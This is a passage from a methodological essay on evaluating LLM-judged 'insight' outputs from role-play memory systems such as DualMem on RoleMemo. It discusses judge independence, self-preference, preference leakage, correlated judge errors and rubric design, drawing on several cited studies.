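A team can delete labels and field names, and can also set the same length limit for every system before any of them generates an insight. A model can then rewrite every output in one style to remove differences in wording. Chae and colleagues did this with their 90 research proposals, using Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges. Their prompt came from Si, Yang and Hashimoto, who had written it for a study of research ideas. The labels still changed the scores of the rewritten proposals, so rewriting does not remove the need to hide the source.

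Rewriting can also change the substance of an insight. One invented insight about the woman with tuberculosis was that she may be staying away to avoid infecting the other singers, and may think the neighbours keep their distance for the same reason. A rewriter might shorten this to "She withdraws for fear of infecting others". The shorter version leaves out the neighbours and turns a possibility into a fact, so it could lose points for both specificity and grounding.

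A rewriter can also improve a weak insight. The other invented example attributed her withdrawal to "emotional discomfort". If the rewriter receives the conversation, it might add that the neighbours' behaviour hurt her, and the judge would then credit the system with an interpretation that came from the rewriter. The rewriter should therefore receive the insight without the source evidence, and its instructions should forbid new claims and require it to keep words such as "may". It should also rewrite the outputs of every system, and the reference annotations if the judge rates them.

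People who don't know the source can then compare a sample of rewrites with their originals and count the claims that were added, lost or made more certain. They should report these counts separately for each system, because a rewriter that usually preserves short, direct insights may damage longer ones. Repeating the guessing test on the rewrites shows whether the rewriting hid the source.

The judge should score both the original and the rewritten insights. If a system keeps its lead after rewriting, and the claims are unchanged, its original style is unlikely to explain the result. If the lead disappears, comparing the claims is essential, because the rewriter may have removed either a style that the judge was overrating or the details that made the insights better.

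## What the judge must be independent of

GPT-5.1 had helped train DualMem-RL, one of the systems it rated in the blind test. Hiding the references and the systems' names doesn't remove a connection like this.

### Four kinds of independence

A fully independent judge would meet four conditions, each about a different part of the test:

- The annotations: the judge has not seen them, either in its prompt or in its training.
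- The annotator: the judge is neither the model that wrote the annotations nor a close relative of it.
- The systems: neither the judge nor a close relative wrote any of the outputs it rates.
- The training signal: the judge's scores did not train any of the systems.

Two models are closely related if they belong to the same family or if one was trained on the other's output. Leaving the references out of the prompt only helps make the judge independent of the annotations. The other dependencies come from how the models and systems were built, so changing the prompt doesn't remove them.

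The table shows the ties in the blind test on RoleMemo.

| Source of the insights | Model that wrote them | Training on DeepSeek-V3.2's annotations | Training on GPT-5.1's scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O-Mem\* and PreMem\* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | None |
| DualMem-SFT | Qwen3-4B | Direct | None |
| DualMem-RL | Qwen3-4B | Probably indirect, through reference replies | Direct |
| Reference annotations | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not applicable | None |

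GPT-5.1 comes from a different company than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-4B, so it has no obvious tie to the annotator or to the models behind the systems. A hidden tie can't be ruled out because developers rarely disclose their training data.

The table also helps rule out a simple bias in GPT-5.1 toward DeepSeek-V3.2's usual writing style. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote both PreMem\*'s insights, which averaged 4.29, and the reference annotations, which averaged 4.67. With that bias alone, GPT-5.1 should have rated both highly. Its ratings could still favor the particular style that RoleMemo's prompts specified, which DualMem-SFT learned and PreMem\* did not.

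### What GPT-5.1 rewarded

During DualMem-RL's training, the model read a conversation in parts and built a memory of facts and insights. A separate role-playing model, which didn't change during training, then used that memory to answer a query. GPT-5.1 scored the answer for format and in-character quality, and training made the first model more likely to write memories that led to high-scoring answers.

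An insight could therefore raise the reward only by helping another model write a better reply, so DualMem-RL had less opportunity to learn which wording in an insight GPT-5.1 tends to score higher.

However, the judge probably saw a reference reply when it assigned rewards. When GPT-5.1 evaluates replies, its prompt includes a reference reply by DeepSeek-V3.2, and Zhang and colleagues say that training and evaluation use the same judge. If the prompt was also the same, memories that led to replies like DeepSeek-V3.2's would have received higher rewards. A reference reply often restates the reference insight in different words, as in the case of the exhausted user. DualMem-RL could therefore have learned the annotator's interpretations without training on any reference insights, which would help explain why its insight recall was higher than DualMem-SFT's.

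The criteria for replies also resemble those for insights. "Logical quality" rewards replies that contain key insights and penalises hedging such as "it depends on you". "Character consistency" is similar to persona plausibility. Training on these criteria would favour decisive interpretations that suit the character. GPT-5.1 might then rate such insights highly in the blind test, even when the evidence supports a more cautious reading.

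The reward cannot explain DualMem-SFT's average of 4.57, but the model's training on the annotations could. A high score for one version therefore doesn't rule out training as the explanation for the other version's score.

### The other checks on RoleMemo

One of three further checks that Zhang and colleagues report uses a test set written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. DualMem-RL kept its high insight recall on this set (0.78, against 0.38 for the best existing system), and its lead over the best existing system in reply quality grew slightly, from 0.15 points to 0.20. But we learn little from this check about the tie to GPT-5.1, because GPT-5.1 again judged the replies. The set also has no blind ratings of insights.

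The second check compares GPT-5.1's ratings of replies with those of two people. GPT-5.1's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.82 and 0.84, close to the 0.88 between the two people. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-5.1 follows human judgement and that the scores don't just reflect training towards GPT-5.1's preferences. But the two people had the same inputs as GPT-5.1, presumably including the reference replies. A correlation can also miss favouritism. If GPT-5.1 had added 0.2 points to every reply based on DualMem-RL's memory, its correlation with human ratings of those replies would not have changed.

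In the remaining check, Gemini 3 Pro scored replies as a second judge, and its agreement with GPT-5.1 was above 99%. The formula averages the relative difference between the two judges' scores over four criteria and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d}\frac{|s_d^{\text{GPT}} - s_d^{\text{Gemini}}|}{s_d^{\text{GPT}}}.$$

Here $s_d$ is a judge's average score for one system on criterion *d*. This measure is high for almost any two sets of scores because the averages all lie between about 3.3 and 4.4. The table applies the measure to pairs that should not agree by comparing GPT-5.1's scores for O-Mem with its scores for other systems.

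| Scores compared with GPT-5.1's scores for O-Mem | Information | Logic | Consistency | Attractiveness | "Agreement" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O-Mem, scored by Gemini 3 Pro | 4.09 | 3.58 | 4.19 | 4.15 | 99.3% |
| DualMem-RL, scored by GPT-5.1 | 4.22 | 3.78 | 4.37 | 4.27 | 95.3% |
| No memory at all, scored by GPT-5.1 | 3.65 | 3.29 | 4.08 | 4.02 | 94.5% |

Two different systems "agree" at 95.3%, and even an agent with no memory reaches 94.5%, so an agreement figure above 99% shows much less than it seems to.

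The scores are better evidence. GPT-5.1 puts DualMem-RL 0.185 points ahead of O-Mem, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had no part in the training, puts it 0.188 ahead. This suggests that GPT-5.1 doesn't favour replies from the system it trained more than another judge would. The comparison is supposed to cover a random sample of 200 queries, but all twelve of GPT-5.1's averages match those for the full set of 2,156 to two decimal places. The two judges may therefore have scored different sets of replies, which weakens the comparison. Gemini 3 Pro also did not rate any insights with the three-part rubric, which would have been the direct test.

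### Judges that rate their own output

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate outputs from its own model or model family higher than they deserve. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question.

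For each answer, they compared the rank from its own model with the average rank from the other seven judges. If $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge *k* gives to model *j*'s answer to question *q*, the bias is

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \ne j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}.$$

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2. Because the judges are compared on the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes better answers than its competitors.

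All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the models' names did not reduce it. On the 200 questions where the judges ranked the answers both ways, the bias was 1.15 places with names and 1.24 without. The judges were probably responding to something in the answers, such as their style or medical reasoning.

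The results for ratings were less consistent. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on a 0-to-5 scale, possibly because it scores all answers strictly. A team that uses ratings, as the blind test on RoleMemo does, should therefore look at the gap between systems under each judge rather than the raw scores.

### How much of it is bias

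A judge may rank its own answer higher because the answer is better and the other judges have missed this. Ansari and colleagues can't rule this out, because their physician review is incomplete. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) supports this explanation with tasks that have correct answers. Strong models favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were right. But when their answers were wrong, strong models tended to prefer them more often than weak models preferred their own wrong answers.

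One way to separate quality from bias is to use human ratings as a baseline. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected 5,364 responses from nine models, and three people rated each one. The same nine models then rated the responses. The researchers fitted a regression of the form

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{family}] + \eta_d + \epsilon,$$

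where $\tilde{S}$ is judge *j*'s score and *S* is the average human score for the same response. The constant $\alpha$ and the term $\delta_j$ allow for a judge's general leniency, $\beta_j$ for how closely it follows people, and $\eta_d$ for differences between criteria. The error term is $\epsilon$. The two terms of interest are $\gamma_j$, the bonus for the judge's own responses, and $\lambda_F$, the bonus for responses from other models in its family.

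In one of the paper's simulated examples, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, with the other terms left out. When people score a response at 0.5, the judge would then give it 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did.

In the real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses a bonus, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. The bonuses were small, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only 0.02 apart, so even a small bonus could change their order. The estimates depend on judges and people otherwise having the same preferences. If a judge favours a style that doesn't matter to people, and also writes in that style, the regression will count this as self-preference.

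In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise the separate objection that studies often look for self-preference on questions the judge got wrong, which tend to be hard ones where it would judge any answer poorly. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. They counted as self-preference only how much more often it chose its own wrong answer.

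On average, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in replications of four earlier studies. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers to reading questions a 30% chance of being the better answer, 6.5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. But self-preference did not always disappear. On general instructions, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance, 22.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

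The 89.6% figure doesn't apply directly to the medical study, which used newer models and a different measure. Uncertainty would not explain GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of 2.94 places well, because random ranking tends to move answers towards the middle of the list, and Sol's answers were already there, at an average of 4.30 out of 8.

Self-preference can also persist when each criterion has a definite answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the programs to check. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if GPT-5 had written the program as if an unrelated model had. These mistakes were rare, since GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly. The ratio was also lower within each difficulty band, at between 7 and 15 in three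 of the four bands and zero in the easiest.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did. Two Llama models, by contrast, tended to overrate their own responses less often than other models' responses.

Some judges therefore do prefer their own output, but less than early measurements suggested, and no single correction would suit every judge. Self-preference has little direct effect on Zhang and colleagues' scores because GPT-5.1 wrote none of the insights. It could affect the scores if another team repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, because that model would be rating its own work for O-Mem\*, PreMem\* and the reference annotations.

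### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a system trained on the judge's own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after a bias that arises when the judge is related to the model that wrote a system's training data. The system picks up habits from that data, and the judge favours those habits because it shares them.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a smaller "student" model was fine-tuned on each set of answers, and the three larger models then compared the students' responses in pairs.

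The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that, so its leakage is 20%. The score for a pair of teachers is the average over their two students.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and it was lower when judge and teacher were less closely related:

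| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not recognise their students' responses. When asked about one response at a time, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. But a small trained classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of the three students had written a response. So the text contained clues to its source, and the judges could react to them without being able to name the student.

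By these results, DualMem-SFT should gain little from a judge unrelated to DeepSeek-V3.2. But the leakage score can miss a preference that two judges share. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero (−0.1% with Mistral 7B). That could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both favoured the same traits in both students. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could share preferences too, although they come from different companies. RoleMemo also has a small trained model and questions without a single right answer, both of which were associated with more leakage in the experiments.

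The closest comparison for DualMem-RL is an experiment in which students learned from a teacher's choices between pairs of responses. Leakage was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when students were fine-tuned on the teacher's text. This is mildly reassuring about the reward from GPT-5.1. But DualMem-RL received new scores throughout 500 training steps, which gave it more chances to adapt to the judge than a fixed set of choices would.

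### What a panel of judges can fix

A common remedy for ties between models is to use several judges from different families. If only one judge has a tie, the others dilute its bias. Suppose every judge overrates a system by *c* points, and one of *k* judges adds a further *b* points because of a tie. The panel's average bias is then

$$c + \frac{b}{k}.$$

With *c* = 0.2, *b* = 0.3 and five judges, the bias is 0.26 points. Leaving out the judge with the tie reduces it to 0.20. All the judges share this remaining bias, so neither averaging their scores nor leaving one out reduces it.

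Pombal and colleagues found that using a panel of judges reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When five judges from different families voted on GPT-5's programs, the ratio fell from 20 to about 4. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. On tests that every model's program had failed, they agreed more often than chance would predict about which ones to mark as passed.

Shared errors of this kind are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are correlated, especially among accurate models and those with the same developer or base architecture. A panel of the best available judges may therefore share many mistakes even if the judges come from different companies.

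Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel provides. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on items that 100 people had labelled. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar{\phi}$, a panel of *k* judges is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

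independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At that correlation, no panel could be worth more than 2.6, however many judges it had.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, though nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

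"Right" here means matching the majority of people, on items chosen to include many that people disagreed about. Some of the shared errors may come from understanding the labels differently than people did. For example, the nine judges used "contradiction" too often. Judging insights leaves at least as much room for differences in how labels are understood.

The problem also affects statistical tests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system was significantly better than another only if they ignored the shared errors.

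Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and models built to make decisions made many of the same mistakes. Both may read rubrics too literally or tend to avoid top marks, but the data could not separate these explanations from others, such as similar training.

Leaving out one model family at a time shows whether a result depends on a tie to that family. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's own family from their reference panel on HealthBench, GPT-5's self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to about 1.67. The full panel had masked some of the bias because it included another model from GPT-5's family.

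Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) applied the check in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, which tests document-search products, including one from their own company. Three judges from different families graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The GPT judge cast the deciding vote for an OpenAI product in 1 of 544 gradings, and the ranking was the same without it. They did not report this check for the Gemini judge, which was the same model that Google's product used. They describe their panel as "a mitigation for self-preference, not a guarantee of independence". Their judges had the correct answers and were unanimous 98.9% of the time, so one vote rarely changed the result. A single vote could matter far more when judges rate insights without a reference answer.

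The same approach would work well for RoleMemo because the insights already exist. Researchers could have judges from at least two other model families rate them with the same three-part rubric, then report the gap between systems for each judge. GPT-5.1 scores DualMem-RL 0.05 points higher than DualMem-SFT. If the other judges scored it lower, the reward would be a likely reason for the disagreement. If they all scored it higher too, a bias peculiar to GPT-5.1 would be less likely, but all the judges could still be overrating the same style.

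## Whether the rubric measures insight quality

The fourth premise of the blind test is that persona plausibility, evidential grounding and specificity together measure how good an insight is. If they don't, adding judges won't help, because every judge applies the same criteria.

### Eight qualities an insight can have

A reader might want at least eight things from an insight, and the rubric clearly covers three of them.

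| Quality | Meaning | In the rubric? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | This character could see things this way | Yes |
| Grounded | The evidence supports it | Yes |
| Specific | It would not fit most other people | Yes |
| True | It gives the actual motive, pattern or cause | No |
| Deep | It finds a cause that is not obvious, or one that explains several observations | Partly, under specificity |
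| New | The reader did not already know it | No |
| Useful | It leads to a better reply or decision | No |
| Complete | Together with the system's other insights, it covers what matters | No |

An insight can be plausible and well grounded but false. The woman with tuberculosis may avoid choir because she fears stigma or because she fears infecting the other singers, and the evidence fits both. A counsellor could ask a real person about her motive, but RoleMemo's characters are fictional, so the only "true" motive is the one in the reference insight that DeepSeek-V3.2 generated.

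Usefulness also needs its own measure, because an insight could score 5 on every criterion and still make no difference to the reply. One of DualMem-RL's insights, written for a vocational counsellor character, is that organisations give team-building roles to women because of structural bias and not ability. When the user asked whether to refuse the next team-building assignment, the role-playing model's reply didn't use the insight and gave generic advice on both sides.

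The rubric also mixes some of these qualities. Persona plausibility and specificity both exclude generic statements, so a generic insight can lose points twice. Specificity also requires an interpretation to be "substantive" and "non-trivial", which is closer to depth. A judge would have trouble scoring the statement that the woman misses choir when it clashes with her clinic appointments, because it is specific but trivial. This overlap may be one reason the three average scores were so similar for each system.

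Rubric criteria often overlap in what they measure. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the scores on five supposedly distinct criteria were so closely correlated that they probably reflected two or three underlying qualities. Each criterion still affected some decisions to accept or reject work.

A judge can give similar scores on different traits without a halo effect, in which one overall impression shapes every score. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 judges scored essays on several traits, and the raw correlations between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Much of this correlation arose because good essays tend to be good in several ways. Allowing for that reduced the average correlation to 0.26.

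### Four hard cases

A system might write that a woman cares deeply about others but sometimes hides her own worries. This statement is flattering and fits almost anyone. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such statements as personal the Barnum or Forer effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that people often rate a description more favourably when they believe it was written for them, even if the text is identical. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) uses the effect to explain why people on Chinese social media find DeepSeek's fortune-telling accurate. These people connect its general statements to events in their own lives.

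An LLM judge could do something similar, because it has a character profile and can easily find a detail in it that fits the insight. The specificity criterion is meant to prevent this, but the judge gets only one character at a time and has to estimate whether the insight would fit others.

In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on insights from reviews of scientific papers. They moved each claim to an unrelated paper and checked whether it still held. In reviews written entirely by LLMs, 24.0% of claims still held, compared with 21.5% in human reviews. But only 4.3% of the LLM claims named something concrete, such as a table or equation, compared with 23.4% of the human ones. A judge that looks for names and numbers would therefore rate the human claims as much more specific, even though the two groups differed very little when moved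 to unrelated papers.

The same test would work for RoleMemo. Researchers could show the judge an insight alongside a different character's profile and conversation. If the insight still scored well, it would be too generic.

An insight can be obvious but right, such as "The woman is probably hurt that her neighbours avoid her." This takes little interpretation, but a counsellor who missed it would be doing a poor job. Under the rubric it might score 5 for plausibility, 5 for grounding and 2 for specificity, an average of 4. The low specificity score would be less fair for a counsellor's memory than for a system that proposes research ideas, where an obvious answer has little value.

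Another system might confidently write that the woman learned in childhood that illness drives people away. The excerpts neither support nor contradict this. The grounding criterion excludes unsupported insights, so a careful judge should give the claim a low score.

Many cases are harder because the evidence fits several explanations. Whether evidence *E* supports an explanation *H* over a rival *H′* depends on the likelihood ratio

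$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid H')}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the evidence favours *H*. If the woman would be about as likely to miss choir whether she feared stigma or feared infecting others, the ratio is close to 1, and the evidence doesn't favour either explanation. GPT-5.1 rates one insight at a time, so it has to generate the rival explanation itself.

The rubric also has no criterion for how certain an insight sounds. "She may fear stigma" and "she fears stigma" could receive the same score, although only the first matches the evidence. Zhang and colleagues warn that systems like theirs may make confident psychological statements without enough evidence, and they recommend that applications show uncertainty, which this rubric does not reward.

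DualMem-RL inferred that the manuscript restorer had a "hands-on" character by merging a chance discovery about an account book with the deliberate handling of some koi. This mistake should lower only the insight's grounding score. If the judge detected it and gave the insight 5 for plausibility, 2 for grounding and 5 for specificity, the average would be 4, the same as for the obvious but correct insight. Even if the restorer had deliberately touched both objects, two events would be weak evidence of a lasting trait.

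Averaging scores works poorly here because a false insight gains little value from being specific. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes the general problem that an answer can get unearned credit from a simple total when one criterion is a prerequisite for another.

### Overlap with the annotation prompt

The rubric closely resembles the instructions that DeepSeek-V3.2 followed when it wrote the reference insights.

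| Instruction for writing the reference insights | Closest criterion in the blind test |
| --- | --- |
| Reflect the character's own way of thinking, not common sense | Persona plausibility: fit the character and avoid generic statements |
| Be derivable from specific behaviour, dialogue or events | Evidential grounding: be derivable from the conversation |
| Require at least two steps of reasoning, and preferably reveal something counter-intuitive | Specificity: be a substantive, non-trivial interpretation |
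| Require at least two kinds of fact | No direct equivalent |

The reference insights had also passed Zhang and colleagues' automated check for dependence on the character before GPT-5.1 gave them 4.65 for specificity, so they are a less independent upper bound than they seem.

Because of this overlap, a reference-blind judge can reward insights for following the annotation guidelines, which DualMem-SFT learned from thousands of examples. This is legitimate if the guidelines describe what users want from an insight, because a system that learns to follow them has then improved. The blind test would then show that training taught a small model to write the kind of insight that RoleMemo's designers wanted. That result is useful, but narrower than a claim about "intrinsic quality".

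The overlap is a problem where the guidelines express a taste rather than a standard of quality. A counter-intuitive explanation isn't better than a plain one if both fit the evidence, but a judge could easily read "non-trivial" as "surprising". DualMem would then gain from having learned this taste.

Two changes to the test would help measure the effect. Researchers could add the judge's three criteria to the prompts for O-Mem\* and PreMem\*, so that every system's prompt includes them. They could also ask counsellors or other likely users to write a second rubric without seeing the annotation prompt.

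The second rubric would need checking too. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes mixing a rubric's real criteria with impostors, such as criteria from a neighbouring field and general statements about quality. If raters find the impostors just as relevant to the task as the real criteria, the rubric isn't measuring anything specific to that task.

### Whether judges apply the criteria

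A good rubric is of little use if the judge doesn't apply it to the text. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with HealthBench, in which clinicians had written separate criteria for each of 5,000 medical conversations. Qwen2.5-7B judged whether answers by four models met each criterion. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict these verdicts from the wording of the criterion alone, and its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88.

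Even a perfect judge could produce this result, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. An answer is more likely to fail a criterion that requires an exact dose than one that requires general advice. The classifier may have learned only which criteria are difficult.

Bagaria and colleagues recognised this and ran two further experiments. In one, another model wrote two answers to the same question, one to meet a criterion and one to violate it. A good judge should accept the first and reject the second. Across 493 pairs, the results were:

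| Verdicts on the two answers | Share of pairs | Expected from coin tosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the good one and rejected the bad one | 37.7% | 25% |
| Accepted both | 21.7% | 25% |
| Rejected both | 22.7% | 25% |
| Accepted the bad one and rejected the good one | 17.8% | 25% |

With the rows combined, the judge accepted 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, so its verdicts depended only weakly on the answers.

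The other experiment kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. Most of the remaining answers failed both versions of the criterion, which is sometimes the correct verdict. For example, an answer that mentions no dose should fail both a criterion that requires the right dose and one that requires a wrong dose. These figures therefore probably overstate how often the judge was wrong.

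The judge and the model that wrote the test material were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each. GPT-5.1 is much more capable. It applied the same three criteria to every insight, so the wording of the criteria can't explain why one system scored higher than another. But if a judge's scores depend only weakly on what an insight claims, real differences between systems will look smaller, and differences in style will affect the scores more.

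Nobody has reported checking whether RoleMemo's judge separates the rubric's criteria, though the check would be easy to run. A researcher could write three flawed versions of a good insight: one generic, one inconsistent with the character and one contradicted by the conversation. Each flaw should mainly lower the score for the matching criterion. If all three scores fell together whichever flaw was introduced, the judge would not be separating the criteria.

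### Two rubrics for the same hints

Rubrics with the same purpose can give very different results. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) studied an assistant that listens to a conversation and offers the user hints of one to three words, such as a name the user is trying to remember. They scored the hints with two rubrics, neither with a reference answer. One was their reconstruction, based on nine principles published by the developers of an earlier assistant, LlamaPIE. The other was LlamaPIE's actual judging prompt.

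The two rubrics' scores for the same 199 hints correlated at just 0.127. For hints from two other models, the correlations were 0.185 and 0.264. Random variation in the scores explains little of this weak agreement. When one judge scored the same items twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.672. If both rubrics were that reliable, correcting for random error would raise the correlation of 0.127 only to 0.127/0.672, or about 0.19.

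A better explanation is that the rubrics measure different things. With the reconstructed rubric, the judge saw only the conversation before the hint and rated qualities such as "valuable" and "unobtrusive", so its scores reflect how promising the hint looked. With the original rubric, the judge saw what happened next and gave high scores to hints that the user acted on.

Judges using the reconstructed rubric also favoured the wrong system. One version of the assistant had a profile of the user's past, and the other did not. Two judge models scored the version without the profile higher, by 3.29 to 3.09 and 3.70 to 3.16. Human ratings, most of them from one person, favoured the version with the profile by 4.01 to 3.18. Talukder and Haque therefore drew no conclusions from the reconstructed rubric.

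The judges may have made this mistake because they had not seen the profile. A name from the user's past would look arbitrary to them, while a vague hint would look reasonable. Judges in the blind test on RoleMemo could make the same mistake if the excerpts left out the evidence for an insight.

### Agreement between judges

Judges can also disagree when they use the same criteria. Zou and colleagues had three LLMs rate insights from scientific reviews and reported "very low agreement" on correctness, verifiability and specificity, but gave no coefficient. The low agreement on verifiability and specificity is surprising, because the judges only had to decide whether a reader could locate a claim and whether it named something concrete.

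Their results also suggest that the qualities can conflict. LLM reviews contained far fewer checkable claims than human reviews, but a smaller share of those claims were wrong (25.4%, compared with 33.8%). A system can avoid mistakes by saying little that anyone could check, so a rubric that rewards only accuracy would favour vague insights. The low agreement between judges makes the exact error rates uncertain.

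High agreement between judges would not show that the rubric measures insight quality, because judges can share a mistake. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. A judge using that rubric may give a high score to a fluent answer that falsely states a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days.

One study tested several rubrics by having a model write answers that would score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The rubric with the second-highest agreement between judges (0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha) was the easiest to fool, with 52% of attempts succeeding. The one with the lowest agreement (0.32) was the hardest, at 30%. A third model decided which attempts had succeeded. People who checked a sample of the attempts it had marked as successful agreed on about 73% of them, so the success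 rates are approximate.

### Scoring by criteria or by overall preference

Experts may recognise good work without being able to list everything that makes it good. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs at three intended levels of quality, from prompts asking for different degrees of depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs with an expert-written rubric or chose the better output in each pair.

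The lawyers' preferences matched the intended order much more closely than their rubric scores did, with average rank correlations of 0.908 and 0.150. These figures overstate the difference because, with three levels and no ties, the correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so small changes in the scores can change it a lot. In individual comparisons, the output intended to be better won 66.9% of the time by preference and 54.2% by rubric, where chance is 50%. Choosing was also faster than scoring with the rubric, at a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7.

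The rubrics often failed to distinguish between outputs. When two outputs were compared on a single criterion, they received the same score about three quarters of the time. If every draft mentions the relevant clause in a contract, a criterion that checks for the clause won't identify the draft that explains it best.

These results don't show that preferences are always better. The intended order is only a proxy for quality, and the better outputs were usually longer, which may have influenced the lawyers' choices. The rubrics also focused on the content required for each task, while the prompts varied depth and nuance, so a rubric designed to measure those qualities might have done better.

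Eight LLM judges showed the same pattern. With GPT-5.4, better outputs earned more points for good content but lost them through deductions. Ignoring the deductions brought its rubric scores much closer to the intended order. The way a rubric combines its criteria can therefore hide a difference that is visible in the individual scores.

For RoleMemo, researchers could show a judge two systems' insights about the same character and ask which are better, without giving it any criteria. If the judge usually preferred PreMem\*'s insights, the rubric would probably be missing something important. This comparison should supplement the rubric rather than replace it, because a preference doesn't show what made an insight better.

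### What a better rubric needs

Each criterion should measure one thing. Roy and colleagues check whether a criterion covers a single behaviour, is consistent, can be judged from the available material, is concrete enough to apply and has clear limits. Persona plausibility and specificity each cover more than one behaviour, so both need splitting. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has the judge assess one criterion at a time to reduce halo effects. A longer list isn't always better, because *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that criteria can interfere with each other and that judges may ignore any quality not on the list.

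The levels also need descriptions. A rubric for insights might look like this:

| Criterion | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | Nothing supports it, or something contradicts it | It fits the evidence, but so does another likely explanation | The evidence favours it over other likely explanations |
| Fit with the character | It conflicts with the profile | It is compatible with the profile | It follows from values or experiences in the profile |
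| Specificity | It would fit most people | It would fit most people in this situation | It depends on details about this person |
| Depth | It repeats a fact | It explains one fact | It explains several facts through one cause |
| Certainty | It presents a guess as a fact | It is slightly too confident or too cautious | Its wording matches the strength of the evidence |

Under this rubric, the reference insight about stigma would probably score 3 for grounding but lose points for certainty, because it rules out physical discomfort without enough evidence. The explanation about infecting the singers would also score 3 for grounding but could score higher for certainty, because it is hedged with "may".

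To score grounding, the judge should quote the remarks that support the insight and any that count against it, then state the best rival explanation. In the manuscript restorer's case, this would put the chance discovery and the deliberate check side by side, making the difference easier to notice.

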